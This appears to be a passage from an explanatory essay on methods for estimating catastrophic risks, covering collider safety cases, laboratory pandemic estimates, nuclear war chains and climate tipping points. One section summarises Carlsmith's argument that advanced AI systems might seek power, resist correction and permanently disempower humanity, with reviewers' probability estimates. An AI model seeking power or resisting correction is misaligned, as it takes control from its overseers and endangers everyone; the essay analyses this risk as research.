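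Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. The group used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk from ten years of RHIC was below 2 in 100 million. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that decayed after a tiny fraction of a second would never reach a star but might last long enough to do harm at RHIC.

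Jaffe and colleagues ended up relying mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it to last, a collision to produce one, and that lump to be negatively charged. They gave reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

Kent criticized the limits from cosmic rays, which both groups had at first presented as reassuring in themselves. A limit of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, allows for 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit in the revised RHIC report, 1 in 100,000, allows for 60,000. Kent thought that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but this is a standard step in risk analysis. Kent also argues that people who dislike risk should find a small chance of killing everyone at least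 as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

Both groups had also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the true risk were at their limit, there would be a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the RHIC report described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent offers a guess at how this happened. Let p be the probability of a disaster at RHIC. On the report's most pessimistic assumptions, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 × p dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so

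chance that the Moon survived = e^(−10,000p)

The Moon's survival rules out a large risk of disaster at RHIC, but it is very little evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would still be far too high. The Moon would have had almost no chance of surviving if a disaster were nearly certain, but a 37% chance if the risk were 1 in 10,000.

After Kent's criticism, the revised RHIC paper omitted its reassuring descriptions of the limits. Kent did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The limits are compatible with zero risk, and Kent left open whether the theoretical arguments were enough on their own.

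One of those theoretical arguments soon needed revision. In 1999 physicists thought gravity was much too weak for any collider to make a black hole. New theories then suggested that if space has extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger over tiny distances, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by a process called Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that process. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

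They found that the Earth's long survival under cosmic rays settles only part of the question. An electrically charged black hole would slow down and stop inside the Earth, so if such objects were stable and dangerous, the Earth would already be gone. A neutral one made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through, while a slower one made at the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes. Their argument depends on the distance over which extra dimensions would strengthen gravity:

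- If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs much younger than the ones astronomers see.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars, so errors in those estimates should mostly overstate the danger.

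The legal scholar Eric Johnson explains in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that strong magnetic fields slow cosmic rays before they hit a star, which weakens the evidence from neutron stars and many white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field, although there was some doubt about the data because another method gave a lower mass for one of them. They also make separate arguments about neutron stars. For example, they argue that cosmic rays could hit a companion star and make neutral black holes, which would then reach the neutron star regardless of its magnetic field.

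### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano has spoken of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in a long physics paper is vastly greater than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

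P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would barely change if the stated figure were 10⁻⁴⁰. The same correction would make no practical difference to a risk stated as 10%. The formula applies to any argument that something is very safe, including the safety cases now written for AI systems.

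Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways a safety argument can be flawed. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The calculation may contain an error, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. Or the model, which applies the theory to a particular case, may leave out something important even if the theory is right.

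This last kind of mistake caused the worst accident of the US nuclear test programme. On 1 March 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but the other form, lithium-7, contributed even more. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

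Ord thinks the Bravo error should reduce our confidence in the earlier work on atmospheric ignition, because scientists in the same programme made it after longer study and with better knowledge of fusion. The comparison is a fair warning about experts, but the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo designers wanted an accurate prediction, so any reaction they overlooked would make them wrong. The 1946 report deliberately overstated the danger, and a mistake would have had to be much larger than a factor of three to matter at temperatures a bomb could reach.

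How often do scientific arguments fail? Ord and colleagues collected several rough indications:

| Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers retracted | 0.006% |
| Estimated retractions if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drug doses that hospital staff got wrong | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |

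They also point out that longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a hundred thousand times the risk it was supposed to establish.

None of these rates directly measures how often a serious mistake undermines a safety argument. Most of the flawed statistics came from rounding or copying mistakes, and many errors would not change a safety conclusion, while retractions miss serious errors that nobody has noticed. Ord and colleagues also count the RHIC report's neglect of observation selection effects as a demonstrated flaw, found only after the machine had run for five years. If Thomas is right about those effects, this was a minor flaw at most. The evidence makes it hard to believe that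 a single complicated argument has less than a one in a million chance of a serious mistake, but it is not enough to determine whether one in a thousand is right for a particular physics paper.

### Is the last factor arbitrary?

The least well-supported number in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. A critic can object that their answer just reflects whatever number they put in, and the objection has some merit. In the table, only P(X|not A) varies, while the stated risk stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

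| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

So the correction matters only if the last factor is at least about one in a million. Someone who thinks a danger is absurd even without the safety argument can consistently accept the report's figure. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

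*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, answers the objection by arguing that rough and disputed expert probabilities are unavoidable whenever people have to make a choice. That is true, but it doesn't justify any particular number. A more useful reply is to work backwards from the risk we would accept, as Ord and colleagues do for the LHC. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people. The probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument must be below about 0.15%. Critics and defenders can then discuss whether they believe it is that low, and why.

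The chance that the safety argument fails, and the chance of disaster if it does, both depend on what "the argument" includes. If it means only the evidence from white dwarfs, the other reasons for safety would survive its failure. A disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that don't evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge, so the chance of disaster could still be very small. If "the argument" means all the reasons together, it is much less likely to fail, but there would be little left to protect us if it did. People will underestimate the risk if they combine the low chance of disaster from the first definition with the low chance of failure from the second.

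Ord and colleagues also consider that their own reasoning might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that we should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion figure in their example would rise to about one in ten million.

### What independent arguments add

A second safety argument helps most when it would still hold if the first were wrong. Suppose three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared mistake invalidates all three, the chance that they all fail rises to about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth argument with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

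The safety case for the LHC does well by this standard. The first argument is that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should also be unable to lose their charge, because both processes follow from similar quantum principles. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it, so the Earth's survival provides a second argument, which is more likely to hold if the first fails. The argument from stars assumes that both have failed, and relies mainly on well-tested physics at larger distances. The case for RHIC was less robust. Kent notes that its theoretical arguments and its limits from cosmic rays were not independent, because the limits also rested on theoretical assumptions about strangelets.

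The independence of the people assessing the risk also matters. In 1942 secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists wanted the bomb to be possible. Ord suggests that a separate team should have analysed the problem from scratch, while a "red team" looked for the strongest case against going ahead. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, likewise calls for a devil's advocate, and describes even a one in a million chance of error as alarmingly high when the whole world is at stake. According to CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the governing council asked a panel of five physicists for an independent opinion on the LHC safety papers. However, the panel came from CERN's own scientific policy committee, and Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiment.

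## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying the probabilities

Physics can rule out very few of the catastrophes that people worry about, and it can't rule out a nuclear war or a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. To assess these risks, analysts list the steps that would have to happen, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. This helps because some of the steps may have happened many times, even if the whole sequence never has.

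The Concorde airliner is a simple example. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst on debris and broke open a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. The engineer Martin Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Concorde tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate on slower airliners, and that more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could therefore have counted how often the first two steps happened and estimated the last two from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks this analysis might well have grounded the fleet in time.

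### Chains, trees and networks

An event chain lists the steps in order. For three steps,

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) × P(C if A and B happen)

Every probability after the first is conditional, meaning it assumes the earlier steps have happened. If the analyst estimates each step this way, the multiplication is exact, however closely related the steps are.

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes, so it can include several routes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities p and q,

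AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Here is a small tree, with invented numbers, for a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm:

- A false alarm needs a radar fault OR a software fault. If each has a 10% chance per year, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.
- A launch needs a false alarm AND officers who fail to spot the mistake (5%) AND a leader who then orders an attack (10%). That gives 0.19 × 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.1% a year.

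The second calculation treats the officers and the leader as independent, but an international crisis would put both under pressure. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects, and a table for each event that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. Suppose there is a crisis in one year out of ten. Officers miss 23% of false alarms in a crisis and 3% at other times, and leaders launch in 55% of cases in a crisis and 5% at other times. The averages are still 5% and 10%, but the annual risk rises to 0.27%, nearly three times the first answer, and nine-tenths of it comes from crisis years. The drawback is that a network can need many inputs. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32 probabilities, and for an unprecedented catastrophe there may be no data for any of them.

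### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby argued that certain experiments on influenza were too dangerous to do. The experiments, some of them in Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, studied how bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, recalculated the risk with the same two-step model:

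risk per laboratory per year = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that it then spreads

For the first step, the critics used US records from 2004 to 2010, which show four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level of containment), or about 0.2% a year. They put the probability of the second step at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives 0.01% to 0.12% a year for each laboratory. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years. The critics' upper estimate is about 40 million times higher than that.

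The gap comes from eight adjustments, which multiply together:

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded US infections involved a virus | 4 | Records |
| Ten people have access, compared with about 34 in an average US laboratory | 3.4 | Records |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | Studies of flu vaccines |
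| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some studies |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | Laboratory policy |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption, with some experiments |

The first five make infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make spread 20,000 times less likely. So most of the disagreement is about what happens after a worker is infected, and there are hardly any data on that.

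Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, first challenged the use of the records. If nobody has seen an accident in n laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had started with. They also noted that accidental infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in five other places, including Singapore and the United Kingdom, and that laboratories commonly under-report them. They found three infections in 634,500 hours of work in one US institute's own laboratories, or about 1% per full-time year. That is about 700 times the rate per person that Fouchier started with, although many people with access to a laboratory spend little time inside it.

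A different problem is that several of the safeguards depend on someone noticing the exposure. A worker who doesn't know about it won't take drugs or go into quarantine. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. In Fouchier's calculation, drugs and quarantine together divide the risk by 500. If 5% of exposures went unnoticed, they would divide it by only about 19. Similarly, someone who falls ill despite vaccination is probably someone in whom the vaccine worked badly, so we shouldn't expect it to have its full effect on how much virus that person gives off.

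In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015), Klotz also defended the critics' range for spread, which overlaps with two other estimates (5% to 15% and 1% to 30%). In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time”* (2015), Fouchier objected that Klotz had not justified any specific adjustment for the safety measures in place. This is fair, because a figure for average laboratories must overstate the risk in one with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff. But Fouchier's own figure is too low to believe. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that his laboratory is in practice no safer than average, the risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year, about 3,000 times his estimate. The same problem of model error affects safety arguments in physics.

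### A nuclear war that starts with a crisis over Cuba

Hellman has used an event chain to estimate the risk of nuclear war. The version in Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), course notes from Stanford, has four steps:

1. Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba. Hellman counted three such events in fifty years, or 6% a year: American missiles in Turkey, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and American missile defences in Eastern Europe.
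2. A crisis follows. This happened once in three cases, so he used one third.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon: 10% to 50%.
4. The conflict grows into a full-scale war: 10% to 50%.

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba.

The first two numbers come from the historical record, but the evidence is thin because the second rests on a single crisis. The third is a judgement about what people in 1962 knew. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of war at about 1%, while Kennedy put it at between a third and a half. Hellman discounted the lower figure because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to resist an invasion. Using Bundy's 1% would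 make the result at least ten times lower.

In his later chapter, Hellman merged the first two steps into a single rate of major crises, because fewer inputs leave less room for error or unconscious bias. He also widened the estimate to cover all causes, and got about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He argued that 10% a year is too high because 66 years had passed without a nuclear war. He thought 0.1% is too low because there would be roughly fifteen major crises in a thousand years at the past rate, and at least one would probably end in war.

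Dividing the estimate by the rate of major crises helps test whether it is plausible. With one major crisis in 66 years, a risk of 1% a year would require each crisis to have about a two in three chance of ending in nuclear war, which is higher than the odds Kennedy gave. A risk of a third of a percent a year would require a 22% chance per crisis. Reaching the middle of Hellman's range therefore requires a large contribution from smaller crises and accidents, which he lists but does not add up. In *Reflections*, a later chapter of the same book, Scouras concludes that none of the methods the book covers, including this one, is enough alone.

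### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain for AI dates from April 2021. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The worry is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objectives might seek it and resist correction. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

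0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

After the first step, Carlsmith saw the most hope of avoiding catastrophe in the two premises he considered least likely, giving each 40%. One is that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive to use. Developers select systems by performance, without directly controlling their objectives, but he thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The other is that serious failures would grow until AI had permanently disempowered nearly everyone. The previous step requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which would give people strong reasons to respond before things got much worse.

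Carlsmith warned against taking the final probability too seriously. It ranged from 1% to 40% when he used low or high values for every step, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Separate steps do make the estimate easy to update. For example, anyone who now considers the first premise settled can drop it and multiply Carlsmith's other five numbers, which gives about 8%.

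Twelve outside reviewers gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Six gave 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more. In 2023 a group of superforecasters answered the same questions, and Carlsmith (2023) reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The table compares their answers with those of Carlsmith and two of the reviewers, David Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo.

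| Premise, given the ones before | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
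| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| *Product of the six* | 5% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| *Overall estimate given* | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about the first and last premises, but their overall probabilities differ by a factor of about two million. They differ by a factor of 750 on the third premise and 190 on the fifth. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that they could disempower humanity permanently. Kokotajlo expected alignment (giving AI systems the intended objectives) to be hard, and saw many ways the world might get no useful warning. If each had given only an overall probability, readers could not have seen where they disagreed or why.

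The superforecasters expected the technology sooner than Carlsmith did and thought it harder to make safe, but they were far more confident that people would contain the damage. They also gave the last premise a low probability, but as Carlsmith notes, whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record offers little guidance.

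### Too many steps, or too few routes

In the last two columns of the table, the overall estimate is higher than the product. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make any event look unlikely. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, multiplying the remaining two gave him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. This gap suggests that Silver's figures for the last two stages had not assumed success in the first four. It is better evidence that 2% was too low than Trump's nomination is, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

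Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give too low an estimate, because of three habits. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. They forget other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so the product falls with every step they add. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and twenty give about 1%.

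Multiplying probabilities can also raise the estimate of disaster, if the analyst lists the steps needed for survival instead. Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest estimate, thought that survival required many things to go right. With six necessary steps at 80% each, the chance of disaster is 74% if the steps lead to survival and 26% if they lead to disaster. An analyst who habitually chooses middling numbers can therefore reach a high or low estimate depending on the framing.

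Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to the longer version. He also agreed that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for these routes. His figure also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

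Shortening the list of steps is also risky, because one vague step can hide several that all have to happen. Calling this kind of reasoning a "fallacy" doesn't show that a particular chain is wrong. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time. The opposite mistake is to list many routes to disaster and overestimate the probability of each, which makes the total too high, as TFD observes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance of disaster, but if the true figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. People rarely do this calculation and more often just assert that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which makes the overestimate harder to see.

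### Steps that move together

Suppose an analyst thinks that each of six steps has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and considers the two equally likely. The average for each step is 0.5. If the steps are independent, the average of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But if one unknown fact makes them all high or all low, the average is

(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 27%

The second answer is 17 times the first, although the average for each step is the same. For AI, the unknown fact might be how hard alignment is, since this affects whether unsafe systems look attractive, whether they do great damage and whether anyone can stop them.

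Properly conditional probabilities would give the right answer here, but they look strange. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the analyst should become much more confident that all the steps are likely, so the second rises to 82%, the third to 89% and the rest to about 90%. These multiply to 27%. An analyst who assigns 50% to all six steps has ignored the evidence that the earlier steps would provide about the later ones.

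Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. A failure that cost a trillion dollars might frighten governments into banning the systems responsible, which would make the next step less likely. Carlsmith gave this kind of correction significant weight. So we can't allow for dependence by raising every estimate, and have to consider what each step would reveal or provoke.

The average also doesn't show how divided the analyst's view is. In the example, the analyst thinks the risk is equally likely to be 53% or one in a million, which averages to 27%. Finding out which is true would be far more useful than refining any of the six numbers.

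### Checking an estimate

Readers can check most estimates of this kind without expertise in the hazard. The same checks apply to fault trees, Bayesian networks and newer risk models that use AI test scores as inputs.

- Check the units and the scope. Fouchier's figure is for one laboratory for one year, so twenty such laboratories over a decade would carry about 200 times the risk. Hellman's first estimate covers only Cuba.
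- Replace each input with the value that an informed critic would choose. If one or two inputs move the answer by a factor of a thousand, the evidence for those is what matters.
- Look for a single failure that would defeat several safeguards, such as an exposure that nobody notices.
- Read each step as if the earlier ones had just appeared in the news, and see whether its probability still looks right.
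- Estimate the outcome directly, then again with fewer steps. One superforecaster's six answers multiplied to 0.4%, but the same person put the overall risk at 15%. Unless other routes explain the difference, at least one of those seven numbers is wrong.
- List the routes that the chain leaves out, and give each its own probability.
- Compare the early part of the chain with what has already happened. Nobody can observe a rate of one pandemic in 33 billion years, but laboratories can count infections among their staff, and those counts can show that the first factor is wrong long before anyone tests the last.

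## Judging whether a change would be sudden

An event chain gives a probability, but it doesn't show how fast the harm would arrive. Speed matters because people can often correct a slow decline while it is happening. Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on what it is compared with. If an ocean current stopped over a century, that would be very fast for an ocean, but governments would have far longer to respond than in a nuclear war.

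A sudden change can have a gradual cause. In some systems, a steadily growing pressure has little effect for a long time, and then a slight increase quickly causes a large change. To judge whether a change would be sudden, analysts therefore have to work out how the system responds to the pressure as well as how fast the pressure is growing.

### How a slow push causes a jump

Jumps of this kind depend on feedback, which means that a change affects its own cause. An amplifying feedback makes the original change larger, and a damping feedback makes it smaller. The standard example has one of each:

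dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast x is changing, and a is the outside pressure. The term x amplifies changes by pushing the system further in whichever direction it has already gone. The term −x³ damps them, and it is the stronger of the two when x is far from zero.

The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero. If a = 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, so the system returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable, so the slightest disturbance sends the system toward −1 or 1.

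Suppose the system starts at x = −1 and the pressure, a, slowly rises. The lower stable state moves up and the ridge moves down until they meet at x = −0.577, when a = 2 ÷ (3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value the lower state no longer exists, and x has to move to the upper one, near 1.15. If a rises by 0.001 per unit of time, x takes 385 units to move from −1 to about −0.63, and then only about 20 more to pass +1, even though a rises at the same rate throughout.

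Lowering a to just under 0.385 does not return the system to the lower state, because the upper state is stable there too. Even at a = 0, the system stays in the upper state, at x = 1. It drops to the lower state only when a falls below −0.385. Between −0.385 and 0.385, the system's state depends on its history as well as on the pressure, which is called hysteresis. Removing the whole cause of a change may therefore not reverse it.

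Just after a passes the threshold, however, x is still close to its old value and will return there if a falls again soon enough. According to Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, part of a 2025 report, slow parts of the climate system can cross their thresholds temporarily without tipping, while fast ones may tip even if the crossing is brief.

### Which jumps give warning

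*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes two other ways for a system to tip. One is a random shock. If a stays at 0.3, the lower state is at −0.79 and the ridge is at −0.34, so a single shock that raises x by more than 0.45 tips the system. At a = 0, the shock would have to raise x by more than 1.

The other is a push that comes too fast for the system to follow. The equation above can't tip in this way when a rises, but another simple one can:

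dy/dt = y² − 1 + v

Here y is the system's position relative to conditions that are shifting at speed v. When v = 0, the system rests at y = −1 and the ridge is at y = +1. The two points move closer together as v rises. If v is above 1, no resting state remains and the system falls behind for good. This threshold applies to the speed of the shift, whatever level the conditions have reached.

Only a slow push reliably gives warning, through a process called critical slowing down. Small shocks, such as changes in the weather, disturb a system all the time. Far from a threshold it recovers quickly. Near a threshold the pull back towards the resting state gets weaker, so each disturbance lasts longer and new ones arrive before the old ones have faded. The disturbances add up, and the system swings more widely, which raises its variance. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely,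 which raises its autocorrelation. If r is the rate of recovery and s the strength of the shocks, then for small shocks

variance = s² ÷ 2r

autocorrelation = e^(−r × time between measurements)

In the first equation, r = 3x² − 1 at the resting state, so we can calculate both warning signs.

| Pressure a | Resting state | Recovery rate r | Variance, compared with a = 0 | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
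|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

A random shock can tip a system while a is constant. In that case r is constant too, and neither measure shows a trend beforehand. A fast push may leave too little time to measure a trend and can cause false alarms. In a simple ocean model used in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), the usual indicators also signalled tipping in runs that did not tip.

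For warning signs to appear in time, the push has to be slow compared with the system's own recovery. Lohmann simulated 10,000 runs of a system that crossed its threshold fairly quickly, and the warning signs became clear only long after the crossing. When the push is slow enough, the warning can come very early, but detecting it may take a long record. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, after about 550 years of monitoring.

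Lohmann also points out that slowing down looks much the same before a small change as before a large one. Researchers need a realistic model of the system to tell which is coming, although they had hoped to use the warning signs without one.

### Can anyone date a collapse of the Atlantic circulation?

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps the water sink by making it denser. A weaker circulation brings less salt north, which makes the northern water lighter and weakens the circulation further. Global warming could start this amplifying feedback by heating the surface and adding fresh water from rain and melting ice. Global Tipping Points warns that a collapse would undermine food and water security worldwide and bring severe winters to north-western Europe.

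Continuous measurements of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in a region of the North Atlantic that tends to cool when the circulation weakens. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. Variance and autocorrelation in this record have both been above their normal range since about 1970. They fitted a model with the same kind of threshold as in the first equation, assumed that the circulation had been moving steadily towards the threshold since 1924, and calculated when it would reach it.

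Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen first estimated that the Atlantic Ocean current would collapse between 2025 and 2095, as reported in Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. A reader then found a mistake in the code. *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) moved the estimate by eight years, to 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109.

That interval is valid only if the model is roughly right. For example, if they subtract the global average once instead of twice, the date becomes 2123, with an interval from 2075 to 2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because the result matched other estimates of the circulation better. Their analysis also shows that the useful warning period is short. With 50-year stretches of data, a rise in variance becomes detectable about 60 years before the threshold. By about 20 years before the threshold, a random shock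 would probably tip the system before it got there.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip, and it gave a tipping date every time. The dates can also be wrong when the model fits the data well. When the researchers simulated a slightly more realistic ocean model, the Ditlevsens' model fitted the results about as well as it had fitted the real record, but the dates tended to be too early.

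Ben-Yami and colleagues also found problems with the temperature record. Ships took few measurements in the 19th century, and the method used to fill the gaps smooths out variation where data are scarce, so variance seems to rise as coverage improves. Using other temperature datasets, they got collapse dates as late as the 3000s for the same measure of the circulation. With a different measure, the range extended beyond the year 4700, and some versions of the data gave no collapse. They summarize the range as 2050 to infinity.

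This is a strong objection to the date, and correcting the code doesn't answer it, since eight years is tiny compared with a spread of centuries. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the circulation has become less stable, because Ben-Yami and colleagues report that the slowing down is still statistically significant after allowing for uncertainty in the data, as long as they measure the recovery rate directly instead of relying on variance.

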